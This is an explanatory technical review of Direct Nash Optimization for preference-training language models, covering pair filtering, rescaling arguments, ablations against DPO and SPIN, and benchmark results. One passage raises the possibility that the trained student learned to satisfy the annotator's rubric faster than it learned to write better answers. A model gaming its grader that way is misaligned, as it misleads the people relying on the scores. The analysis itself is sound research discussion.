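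Rosset and colleagues call GPT-4 a "best-effort general preference model" because it scores the candidates side by side. A response's score might depend on the other candidates in the query, so two responses could swap ranks if the other candidates changed. But the ranking within any one query is still consistent, and GPT-4 never rates a second set of responses to the same prompt because each prompt belongs to only one iteration.

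A cycle could still appear across many similar prompts. Suppose responses to some kind of question come in three styles, and the annotator ranks them A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. This is Condorcet's paradox with prompts in place of voters. Chen, He and colleagues' analysis implies that DPO trained on all these pairs could follow the resulting cycle.

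The rules for building pairs determine whether the majority cycle reaches the training data. Assume that the student wrote all three responses. If the styles score 6, 5 and 4 in order of rank, the original rule keeps all three pairs from each prompt and the cycle remains. If they score 5, 4 and 3, only the top style can be the preferred response, so each style beats each of the others equally often and the cycle disappears. The stricter rule that Tsai and colleagues use reverses the cycle. With either set of scores, it keeps only the pair of top against bottom from each prompt, so B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

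The gold response creates a separate problem, which would remain even if the annotator compared every pair. It is one of the five opponents used to estimate each student response's reward, so the estimate gives 80% weight to the win rate against the student and 20% to the win rate against the teacher. The exact reward uses only the student. The difference doesn't matter much when a score explains the preferences, but it moves the equilibrium when they form a cycle. If the teacher always played rock in rock, paper, scissors, the three moves would have equal rewards when the student played rock one time in six and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors. The student would then play rock too rarely, and an opponent who always played scissors would have a 62.5% win rate against it, counting a tie as half a win.

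The claim that DNO-Prct moves towards the equilibrium is most plausible when the annotator's ratings agree with one underlying score, but any good method for maximising that score would do the same. Neither body of experiments shows that DNO-Prct can handle preferences with no such score, and Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test it on intransitive preferences.

### The objection that it is iterative DPO

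Wu and colleagues, who developed SPPO, objected that DNO's practical version is a form of iterative DPO "with the DPO loss instead of their derived DNO loss". They also pointed out that its training data include GPT-4's own responses as gold samples, and that GPT-4 gives each response a numerical score. SPPO gets its preferences from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares responses in pairs. Using PairRM and no help from GPT-4, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The best DNO model reached 33%, but it started from a different version of Mistral and had about ten times as many prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone.

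Rosset and colleagues had already acknowledged the similarity. They write that they designed DNO-Prct to resemble iterative DPO because they wanted DPO's simplicity, and that Self-Rewarding Language Models is very similar in practice. They argue that the exact DNO framework is broader, since it can use a fixed reference policy or other ways of sampling responses, and that it has a different reason for its KL penalty. In DNO, the penalty comes from online learning theory, where staying close to the last policy keeps regret low. In DPO and PPO, by their account, it stands in for a limit on total variation distance that ensures each step is an improvement.

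This is a fair defence of Algorithm 1, but nobody has trained a language model with it. Justifying the same penalty differently does not change the training updates. In his 2024 talk, Rosset even left the choice of loss open, giving both DPO and IPO as suitable options. The published results are therefore evidence about iterative DPO with a strong teacher, strict selection of pairs and some reuse of old data.

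Online DPO, another closely related method, works in small batches. It samples two responses to each prompt, asks an annotator which is better, and keeps the original model as its reference. DNO-Prct collects a much larger batch, rates several student responses together with a teacher's, and resets the reference each iteration.

The DPO loss is the less serious part of Wu and colleagues' objection. When every pair is included, the loss initially changes each response's probability according to its win rate, so iterative DPO can in principle optimize for the same goal as the exact algorithm. The numerical scores matter more because they remove preference cycles among the responses to each prompt before training begins. Replacing the scores with verdicts on all 15 pairs would be a simple change, but it would require many more queries to the annotator.

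## Training only on pairs with a large score gap

DNO-Prct trains on a pair only if the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. The exact DNO loss depends on how much better one response is than the other, while the DPO loss depends only on which is better. Rosset and colleagues argue that a large gap brings the two losses closer together.

### From a soft target to a hard label

For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the exact loss trains the policy towards the probability σ(r_t(x, y⁺) − r_t(x, y⁻)). This soft target is at most σ(1), or about 0.73, but the DPO loss uses a hard label of 1 for every pair. For paper against scissors in the earlier example, the soft target was 0.56.

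Measuring the soft target well would take many verdicts per pair. A win rate estimated from five independent verdicts has a standard error of up to 0.22, almost as large as the true difference of 0.25 between paper and scissors. When the gap is large, five verdicts usually show which response is better, even if not by how much. Rosset and colleagues therefore keep the hard label and look for pairs where it is nearly correct.

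No pair meets that condition on the original scale, so the paper changes the scale. Multiplying both r_t and η by a constant c leaves the target policy unchanged, because that policy depends only on the ratio r_t/η. But the soft target becomes σ(c[r_t(x, y⁺) − r_t(x, y⁻)]), which approaches 1 as c grows. The coefficient β in the practical loss then corresponds to cη. The table gives the soft target for three win-rate gaps, and its last row gives the drawback of each scale.

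| Win-rate gap | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Factor in the error bound, (1 + e^c)² | 14 | 440 | 22,000 | 490 million |

The drawback of rescaling comes from the step in the proof of Theorem 1 that converts errors in probability back into errors in reward. Rescaling moves pairs onto the flat part of the sigmoid, where this conversion magnifies errors most. At c = 1, win-rate gaps of 0.5 and 0.6 give soft targets of 0.62 and 0.65. At c = 10, they give 0.993 and 0.998, which are hard to tell apart using data.

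Rosset and colleagues say only that a larger scale worsens the bound, but their proof implies roughly how much. Rescaling changes the conversion multiple from ηR_max/(1 − σ(1)) to cηR_max/(1 − σ(c)). Since 1/(1 − σ(c)) = 1 + e^c, squaring the multiple and dividing by (cη)² leaves a factor of (1 + e^c)² in the bound on the squared distance. Raising c from 1 to 5 multiplies that bound by about 1,600, so the same guarantee requires about 1,600 times as many pairs.

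Filtering out pairs with small gaps reduces the drawback because it allows a smaller c. To bring every soft target up to 0.92, pairs with a gap of 0.25 need c = 10, while pairs with a gap of 0.5 need only c = 5. The smallest gap in the training data determines how large c must be, but the drawback depends on the largest possible gap, which is always 1.

### What the argument leaves open

The rescaling argument holds η fixed and raises β. The experiments used a β of 0.1 or 0.05 and no explicit value of η. If β = 0.1 and c = 5, then η must be 0.02. The exact update for a pair with a win-rate gap of 0.5 would then change its log-odds by 0.5/0.02 = 25, multiplying the odds by about 70 billion. So at this β, the hard label is a good approximation only to a very large exact update.

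Tsai and colleagues point out that varying β at a fixed margin would test the scaling argument, but they did not do this. Their search over the optimiser's learning rate does not replace that test.

Training on a hard label has no finite optimum, even when the score gap is large. At β = 0.1, training on a soft target of 0.92 would stop increasing the difference between the two log-ratios at 25, while training on a hard label would keep increasing it past 46, where the predicted probability is 0.99. The rule of at most one epoch per iteration therefore helps limit the size of each update, as η does in the exact algorithm.

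The argument also concerns gaps in win rate, while the filter measures gaps in rubric score, and a six-point rubric gap can correspond to the same win-rate gap as a one-point gap. Suppose one candidate scores 6 and the other five score 0. Counting a tie as half a win, the best response has an estimated win rate of 1.0 and the others 0.4 each, a difference of 0.6. If five candidates score 6 and one scores 5, the estimated win rates are 0.6 and 0, which also differ by 0.6.

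A six-point gap is still more likely than a smaller one to persist in a second rating, so the filter helps guard against noisy scores. But it doesn't ensure that the soft target is near 1 at any particular scale. Tsai and colleagues describe it as a modelling approximation whose validity they have not measured.

### Two tests of the filter

The 2024 test used offline DPO instead of the full iterative procedure. Rosset and colleagues trained one model for an epoch on all 63,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback, and another on the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least 1 on a 10-point scale. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.0% to 9.60% in the unfiltered run and to 11.60% in the filtered run, even though the filtered run had a third fewer updates.

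This is encouraging but weak evidence. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about one point, and the paper reports no repeated runs or length-controlled results for this test. The pairs came from a fixed dataset with responses from several models, whereas most of the pairs in DNO-Prct come from the student. Selecting for a large gap may also have raised the average quality of the preferred responses, which would help even if the size of the gap didn't matter.

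For the sweep in the 2026 re-implementation, Tsai and colleagues used the iterative procedure to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three iterations at each of five minimum margins, with at most 2,000 updates per iteration. GPT-4o was the annotator, the judge and the opponent.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Average score, preferred / rejected | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
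|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 / 3.70 | 36.60% | 41.23% | 2,978 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 / 3.39 | 37.72% | 42.92% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 / 2.01 | 38.99% | 43.54% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 / 1.42 | 37.38% | 40.98% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 / 0.92 | 38.13% | 41.93% | 2,542 |

The length-controlled win rate varied by only 2.4 points across the five margins, with no steady trend. A margin of 3 did best on both measures, but each margin was run only once, and the standard error of a raw win rate in this study is up to 1.9 points. The full procedure in another set of ablations also used a margin of 2 and reached 43.90%, about six points above the margin-2 run in the sweep. The sweep used separate scripts, and single runs can't show how much of the gap came from the scripts and how much from chance, so Tsai and colleagues compare the five margin runs only with each other.

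The most surprising result is that the run with a margin of 5 performed about as well as the run with a margin of 1, despite having 82 times fewer pairs, enough to fill only 57 batches of 32. Either a few very clear comparisons carry most of the useful information, or the larger runs gained little from their additional pairs. The sweep doesn't show which explanation is right, because the number of updates and the mix of pairs changed along with the margin. The teacher wrote the preferred response in about 30% of pairs at margins 1 and 2, and in 35% to 38% at higher margins. Its answers are typically shorter than the student's, which may partly explain why the trained models' answers became shorter.

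The two tests are compatible because the 2024 test compared a filter with no filter, while the 2026 sweep compared only filters of different strengths. Even at a margin of 1, the preferred responses in the sweep averaged 5.78 out of 6, so they were evidently still required to score at least 5. Removing near-ties and mediocre winners could help even if raising the margin further adds nothing. Given the noise, the filter may also have little effect in either setting.

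### The gap or the preferred response

Pairs with a wide score gap usually also have a good preferred response, so gains from the quality of that response can be mistaken for gains from the gap. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt by quality.

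When the preferred response was always the best one, pairing it with the worst response instead of the second-best raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.6% to 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst one, replacing a low-quality preferred response with the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Both changes widened the score gap, but improving the preferred response helped much more.

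Pan and colleagues then built datasets to test each factor separately. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical. They also cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best response with a random one did about as well as pairing it with the worst.

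This fits the 2026 sweep, in which raising the margin from 1 to 5 lowered the average score of the rejected responses from 3.70 to 0.92 but barely changed the average score of the preferred responses or the win rate. This suggests that the minimum score of 5 in DNO-Prct matters more than the margin. However, even the narrow gaps in the controlled test averaged at least 1.3 reward points. If the reward model's scores follow Bradley-Terry, the better response wins about 79% of the time at a gap of 1.3, so the test doesn't show whether near-ties are harmful.

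Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, also tested pairs with narrower gaps. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven that ranged from the lowest score to the highest. Those seven formed 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained a separate model on each kind. They did this for each of four starting models.

Llama 3 8B Instruct reached its best length-controlled win rate, 48.18%, when the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean score and the rejected response two below. Replacing the rejected response with one that scored one standard deviation above the mean lowered the win rate to 34.63%. But the widest gap, between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, gave a win rate about three points below the best. It also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpret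 as possible overfitting. None of the 21 kinds of pair made a model worse than it was before training.

These results support using a margin, but not the largest one available. At its default margin of 2, DNO-Prct is unlikely to select pairs with too large a gap, because it samples only five student responses. The lowest-scoring of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 is much further below. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest of five as the rejected response and sampling more to find a better preferred response.

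Near-ties also caused problems in image generation. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared DPO on all pairs, on the pairs with the largest margins and on those with the smallest. Pairs with large margins gave a stronger signal, and pairs with small margins degraded performance. If four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, DPO gives all six comparisons equal weight, even though only the three that include the first image are clear. The order of the other three images may be annotation noise.

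A fixed margin may become less suitable as training proceeds. Once the student writes mostly good answers, the differences between them are small, and a filter that requires a large gap discards pairs the student could still learn from. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a method for training models to reason, changes the selection partway through. Its first phase pairs the best reasoning strategy for a problem with each alternative, which gives large margins. The second compares attempts that use the same strategy and favours margins below 0.15, so that the model learns subtler improvements. DNO-Prct could similarly lower its margin in later iterations, if the annotator can rank similar answers reliably.

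*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects more generally to selecting pairs by external scores, because doing so treats quality as a property of the pair and overlooks the model being trained. DNO-Prct partly addresses this objection by sampling new responses in each iteration. But its filter uses only the annotator's scores, so it doesn't account for whether the student already strongly favours the better answer.

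### Hard labels without a margin

Hard labels can lead to the correct policy even when the gaps are small. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when preferred responses come from a distribution π_w and rejected ones come independently from π_l:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

The policy shifts towards responses that appear more often among the winners than among the losers. The formula does not use the size of the gap in any particular pair.

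*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the problem from the other direction. It notes that the literature disagrees about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the preferred ones or only slightly worse, and derives the distribution they should come from if the preferred responses come from the reference policy. For DNO's target, this distribution is

π_l(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) exp(−β r_t(x, y)/η).

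In the first step of rock, paper, scissors with β = η = 0.5, the preferred moves come from the current policy, which plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.500, 0.300 and 0.200. The formula gives probabilities of 0.523, 0.257 and 0.220 for the rejected moves. The two distributions are similar, and many of the pairs contradict each other. Yet minimising the DPO loss on them gives the same next policy as the exact algorithm, (0.443, 0.397, 0.160). Paper gains probability because it appears slightly more often among the preferred moves than among the rejected ones.

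The loss has a finite optimum only if every response can be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. In DNO-Prct, a response with the maximum score of 6 can never be rejected, and one that scores below 5 can never be preferred. The ratio π_w/π_l is infinite in the first case and zero in the second, so the loss has no finite optimum. Raising the required score gap leaves fewer responses that can appear in both roles. The filter makes each label more reliable, but it also removes the conflicting comparisons that would limit the update.

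A language model almost never writes the same long answer twice, so conflicting labels can balance out only across similar answers to similar prompts. The ideal distribution of rejected answers also depends on the true win rates, and the purpose of using hard labels was to avoid estimating them.

### Keeping the size of the gap

The alternative to discarding close pairs is to tell the loss how close they are. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose several ways to do this. Write h for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, and g for the gap between the two ratings. Their first method, RDPO, uses the loss

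−log σ(βh − (β/β₁)g),

where a smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. The gap acts as a moving threshold, so a pair with a large gap pushes the policy further than a near-tie. A second method, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty for missing the measured gap:

−log σ(βh) + (g − βh)²/(2V).

The constant V is the assumed variance of the ratings. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss has a finite optimum on a single pair. With g = 0.25, the best value of βh is about 0.60 when V = 1 and about 0.29 when V = 0.1. The more accurate the ratings are assumed to be, the closer this value is to the 0.25 that the exact DNO loss would produce.

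Viano and colleagues tested these methods with three starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, RDPO and ML-RDPO had the highest win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, ahead of DPO and other methods that use only rankings.

Their theory shows the same difficulty as the rescaling argument. The guarantees for known methods that use only rankings contain a factor of e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward, because a label that records only the winner gives little information about the size of a large difference. Accurate rating gaps remove this factor, and the benefit remains when the ratings are somewhat noisy. But the analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and ratings that approximate the hidden reward. A 0-to-6 rubric score would need calibration before it could be used as either that reward or a win rate.

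*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get soft labels from a language model acting as judge:

- ask for the same comparison several times and average the verdicts
- ask directly for a numerical preference score
- read the probabilities that the judge gives to the tokens for each verdict.

The same paper observes that its robust loss reduces to ordinary DPO when the labels are binary, so the additional regularisation disappears as well.

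Averaging repeated verdicts would require many queries in DNO. Reducing the standard error of one win rate to 0.05 can take 100 verdicts, while DNO-Prct rates all six candidates in a single query. Using token probabilities would require fewer queries, since each query would return a degree of preference instead of a single verdict. Averaging these probabilities over a response's opponents would estimate its win rate, and the estimates could go into the exact loss without a margin filter. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 experiments included this method, so they don't show how much DNO-Prct loses by using hard labels.

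## The 2024 experiment on UltraFeedback

In their main experiment, Rosset and colleagues trained the same model in six ways to find out which features of DNO-Prct mattered. The model was Orca-2.5, a version of the open-weight Mistral 7B fine-tuned for one epoch on instruction data from Microsoft's Orca 2 project. All the methods that sampled from the student used DNO's three-way split of the UltraFeedback prompts.

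GPT-4-Turbo was the teacher and annotator, and it was also the opponent and judge on AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers kept the training settings as similar as they could across runs, but supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times lower than most other runs.

| Method | What it trains on | Raw win rate | LC win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.99% | 10.76% | 6.88 |
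| Further fine-tuning, 4 epochs | Preferred answers only | 7.96% | 11.62% | 6.92 |
| Offline DPO, 4 epochs | UltraFeedback's own pairs | 18.22% | 19.49% | 7.38 |
| SPIN, 3 iterations | Teacher always beats student | 16.13% | 16.18% | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive, 3 iterations | Teacher beats student, if the ratings agree | 19.21% | 21.61% | 7.46 |
| DNO-Lookahead, 1 epoch | All of DNO's pairs at once | 18.28% | 18.58% | 7.70 |
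| DNO, 3 iterations | Any answer can beat any other | 24.97% | 22.59% | 7.48 |

The length-controlled (LC) win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. MT-Bench is a separate test of 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The raw win rates have standard errors of up to 1.5 points, and the table has only one score per method.

In early 2024, DNO's 24.97% was above the 22.07% that the AlpacaEval leaderboard gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Better results for small models followed within months. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meng and colleagues in which SimPO, another preference method, brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to an LC win rate of 44.7%. The comparisons between methods remain more useful than the scores, because all six runs started from the same model.

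### What the rejected answers add

For the fine-tuning baseline, Rosset and colleagues trained the model on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, replacing any not written by GPT-4-Turbo with one that was. Four epochs of this training added only about one point to either win rate. Offline DPO used the dataset's existing pairs, filtered for a large score gap, and added 11 points to the raw win rate and 9 to the LC win rate. The researchers conclude that the model learns more from the difference between a good answer and a bad one than from the good answer alone.

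In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that rated its own answers. When they added 11,254 top-rated answers to its fine-tuning data, the new model won 29% of its comparisons with the original fine-tuned model and lost 30%. Training on preference pairs instead produced clear gains.

Other evidence is more favourable to supervised fine-tuning. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers outperformed the AI-feedback methods it tested. Training Orca-2.5 for two more epochs on its original data also raised its LC win rate from 10.76% to 15.90%, almost as high as SPIN's, although its raw win rate reached only 8.17%. DNO's LC advantage over that checkpoint is 6.7 points, compared with 11.8 over the original Orca-2.5. The weak baseline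 may therefore reflect the choice of fine-tuning data and learning rate as much as the limits of supervised training in general.

### Fresh answers and reliable labels

DNO beat offline DPO by 6.8 points on raw win rate and 3.1 points on LC win rate. Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that answers sampled from the current student are better training data than answers from other models. They note that offline DPO had the advantage of four passes over all the prompts, while DNO used each third of them in only one iteration.

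But the two methods differed in more than the source of the answers. DNO's pairs included GPT-4-Turbo's answers, while UltraFeedback's came from a pool of seventeen models, many of them much weaker. DNO also learned from about 214,000 new pairs, compared with 42,000 for offline DPO. Even counting repeated passes over the data, DNO made more updates, at least 3,300 compared with about 2,600 for offline DPO.

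Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also sampled from the current student in every iteration, yet it scored below offline DPO on both win rates, which shows that fresh samples are not enough. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed SPIN to need no annotator in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. SPIN treats every answer in a fine-tuning dataset as better than any answer the model writes to the same prompt. The 2024 DNO experiment used GPT-4-Turbo's answers instead of the dataset's.

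The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the DPO optimum applies to SPIN, where the teacher supplies every preferred answer and the student every rejected one. Training makes an answer more likely if the teacher gives it more often than the student does. The student stops changing once it matches the teacher, and Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits performance. A student that matched its teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, would win half of their comparisons. SPIN won 16%, so the limit cannot explain its poor result.

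Wrong labels are a more likely cause, and the one Rosset and colleagues suggest. SPIN creates about 100,000 pairs per iteration, five for each prompt, and always labels the teacher's answer as better without checking. Nobody rated SPIN's samples, but the ratings of DNO-Restrictive's samples give a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. About 10% of the student's answers outscored the teacher's in the first iteration, 22% in the second and 26% in the third. SPIN would label those pairs the wrong way round.

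DNO-Restrictive adds an annotator to SPIN and keeps a pair only if the annotator rates the teacher's answer as better. This left about 70,000 pairs over the three rounds, compared with nearly 300,000 for SPIN, yet DNO-Restrictive scored 3.1 points higher than SPIN on raw win rate and 5.4 points higher on LC win rate. This is probably the experiment's clearest evidence that the ratings are worth paying for. DNO-Restrictive also beat offline DPO on both measures, but by only one to two points.

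### Letting the student win

DNO also trains on pairs where the student's answer beats the teacher's, or one student answer beats another. Rosset and colleagues compare this with DNO-Restrictive and conclude that training must "allow the student to become the teacher". In their view, a student cannot surpass a strong teacher if it never learns from the cases where it did better.

DNO's lead over DNO-Restrictive is 5.8 points on raw win rate but 1.0 on LC win rate. The raw difference is nearly three standard errors if the two evaluations are treated as independent, but the LC difference could easily be chance. DNO's answers were also about a quarter longer, which may account for much of the raw lead. On LC win rate, checking the teacher's wins helped far more than adding the student's wins. The 2026 re-implementation gave stronger evidence that adding the student's wins helps, with an LC gap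 of 5.9 points on a Llama model.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the student's wins over the teacher, because DNO-Restrictive removes those pairs and one other kind. The table shows the number of new pairs in each round of DNO, excluding those reused from earlier rounds, and the average ratings on the 0-to-6 scale.

| Round | Teacher beats student | Student beats teacher | Student beats student | Total | Average score, student / teacher |
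|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 | 60,800 | 3.46 / 4.99 |
| 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 | 102,600 | 4.61 / 4.62 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 | 50,400 | 5.25 / 4.59 |

Across the three rounds, DNO had about 156,000 pairs in which a student answer won. In almost two-thirds of them, the losing answer was also the student's. DNO's advantage could therefore come from comparing the student's answers with one another, or from having three times as many pairs. A run that removed only the student's wins over the teacher would test the conclusion directly, but the researchers did not report one.

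DNO and DNO-Restrictive began with the same model and identical average ratings, so they should have found the same number of pairs in which the teacher won. In the first round, however, DNO-Restrictive had 42,400 such pairs and DNO had 30,700. Rosset and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that the two methods differed in some further way.

By the third round, the student beat the teacher in 64% of DNO's new pairs. This figure exaggerates the student's gain on the teacher, because a pair required a lead of only one point when the student won but two when the teacher won. If each answer were equally likely to score 5 or 6, the student and the teacher would each lead by one point a quarter of the time, but only the student's leads would produce pairs.

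The student's wins were also concentrated on certain prompts. In the third round, an average of 1.90 of its five answers, or 38%, outscored the teacher's. If each answer had won independently with that probability, at least one would have won on 91% of prompts. The actual figure was 43.6%, so on prompts where any student answer won, more than four of the five did on average. A single low rating for a teacher's answer could therefore produce four or five pairs, all of them wrong if the rating was a mistake.

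### The teacher's falling scores

The average score of the teacher's answers fell from 4.99 in the first round to 4.62 and then 4.59, even though the teacher wrote them before training began. The scores fell as the student improved, and Rosset and colleagues were unsure whether this was a harmless artefact or a sign of a deeper problem.

Each round used different prompts, which can explain at most part of the variation in the teacher's average scores. DNO-Restrictive used the same number of prompts as DNO in each round, presumably the same ones, and GPT-4-Turbo gave the teacher's answers averages of 4.99, 4.77 and 4.87 in its three rounds. In the third round, the teacher scored 0.28 points higher beside DNO-Restrictive's answers than beside DNO's. Each average covers nearly 20,000 answers, so a gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The score of an answer evidently depends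 on the other answers in the same query.

This is a natural result of rating answers side by side. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, suggests that scoring four answers together lets GPT-4 compare them and makes its standards more consistent.

Better student answers don't fully explain the pattern either. In the second round, DNO-Restrictive's student had the higher average score, 4.86 against 4.61, and the teacher also scored higher alongside it. The students' answers did differ in length, and across both runs the teacher's scores were generally lower when the student's answers were longer. The teacher's answers may have seemed incomplete by comparison, but a handful of averages can't establish this.

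The falling scores affect training by making it easier for the student to win. They also weaken the reason for giving the student a smaller margin, which was that the teacher's answers rarely score below 5. The teacher's average score was below 5 in every round. In the third round, the student won 38% of comparisons, and its average lead over all comparisons was 0.66 points. Its lead in the comparisons it won must therefore have averaged at least 1.7 points. Since the maximum score is 6, the teacher's answers in those comparisons averaged no more than about 4.3.

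The ratings also conflict with the benchmark. In the third round, when the student had finished two iterations of training, GPT-4-Turbo gave the student's answers a higher average score than its own. But as the AlpacaEval judge, GPT-4-Turbo chose its own answers in about four comparisons out of five. DNO's raw win rates after each iteration were roughly 10%, 21% and 25%. The first two are approximate values from Tsai and colleagues.

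The results may conflict partly because the two tests used different prompts or different methods of judging. The annotator applies a detailed rubric to six answers at once, while the AlpacaEval judge chooses between two. But DNO trains on the rubric scores, so the student may also have learned to satisfy the rubric faster than it learned to write better answers.

### All the pairs at once

DNO-Lookahead tests whether the order of training matters. Rosset and colleagues shuffled together the pairs from all three rounds of DNO and trained the starting model on them for a single epoch. The starting model could therefore learn from later models' answers, including those written two iterations later.

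Its raw win rate was 18.28% in the paper's table and 18.18% in the text, more than six points below DNO's. Its LC win rate was 18.58%, four points below DNO's. Rosset and colleagues had not expected such a large drop.

Offline DPO did about as well, with 18.22% and 19.49%. DNO's pairs outnumbered UltraFeedback's and included many from stronger students, but training on them offline gave no clear advantage. However, offline DPO made four passes over its data, while DNO-Lookahead made one. Comparing DNO with DNO-Lookahead is still better evidence for iterating than comparing DNO with offline DPO, because DNO and DNO-Lookahead both trained on DNO's pairs.

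The result has at least two possible explanations. Most pairs in the later rounds contain answers from models quite different from the starting model, so they may not address the starting model's mistakes. DNO also updates its reference model during training, which lets the trained model move further in total, while DNO-Lookahead always uses the starting model as the reference. Training on the rounds in order while keeping the starting model as the reference would help separate the two explanations.

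DNO-Lookahead scored highest on MT-Bench, with 7.70 against 7.48 for DNO. Its whole advantage came from the first turn of each conversation, where it scored 8.09 against 7.62. The two were almost level on the second turn. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts. They also point out that MT-Bench does not define what its scores mean, so a judge has no guidance on how a 7 differs from a 5.

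That is a reasonable view, but it applies to every result on MT-Bench. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2, the average over 80 conversations has a standard error of up to 0.22, as large as the difference between DNO and DNO-Lookahead. SPIN, the weakest preference method on AlpacaEval, came second on MT-Bench. The benchmark separates all the preference methods from supervised fine-tuning but can't reliably rank them against each other.

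### Knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic

Rosset and colleagues also checked whether training on preferences had damaged other abilities. They used the six tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard and expected no decline.

| Test | Starting model | DNO, iteration 1 | DNO, iteration 2 | DNO, iteration 3 | SPIN, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
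| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.635 | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.542 | 0.448 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0.818 | 0.834 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.622 | 0.623 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.489 | 0.568 | 0.580 | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.759 |
| Average | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.660 |

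The average score on the six tests rose from 0.652 to 0.675, but accuracy on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. Two-thirds of that drop came in the first iteration. Most of the rise in the average came from TruthfulQA, and the average of the other five tests rose by only half a percentage point.

Rosset and colleagues do not discuss the fall on GSM8K, the only test on which the model got worse. They warn that the leaderboard is a poor match for DNO, because it checks which of several fixed options the model assigns the highest probability, whereas DNO trains the model to write complete answers. This caveat applies to the other five tests, but GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution and end with the correct number, which is closer to what DNO trains.

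SPIN's drop was twice as large, but its rule for choosing winners can't be the only cause. In the original SPIN experiments by Chen, Deng and colleagues, which used different prompts, another fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B gained more than ten points on GSM8K after the first iteration. Orca-2.5 may have had more arithmetic skill to lose than that model, or the UltraFeedback prompts may have given it too little practice, but the DNO experiment tested neither explanation.

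Yuan and colleagues recall that OpenAI's researchers had already found similar declines on public benchmarks when they trained InstructGPT with human feedback, and had called them an "alignment tax". Whatever caused the declines here, DNO's gains on AlpacaEval did not extend to every useful skill.

### The comparison with a 70-billion-parameter model

The paper's abstract also compares DNO with the self-rewarding model from Yuan and colleagues. That model had a raw win rate of 20.44% and an MT-Bench score of 7.25, both lower than those of DNO's 7-billion-parameter model. Rosset and colleagues attribute DNO's advantage at least partly to GPT-4-Turbo's better ratings. They consider the comparison valid because both studies used UltraFeedback and similar rating prompts.

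The rating prompts were similar, but Yuan and colleagues did not use UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned their model on 3,200 human-written examples from the Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of how to rate answers. A Llama 2 chat model then wrote new prompts for the later stages. Their three iterations also differ from DNO's three, because the first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other two used 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs. DNO trained on about 20 times as many new pairs.

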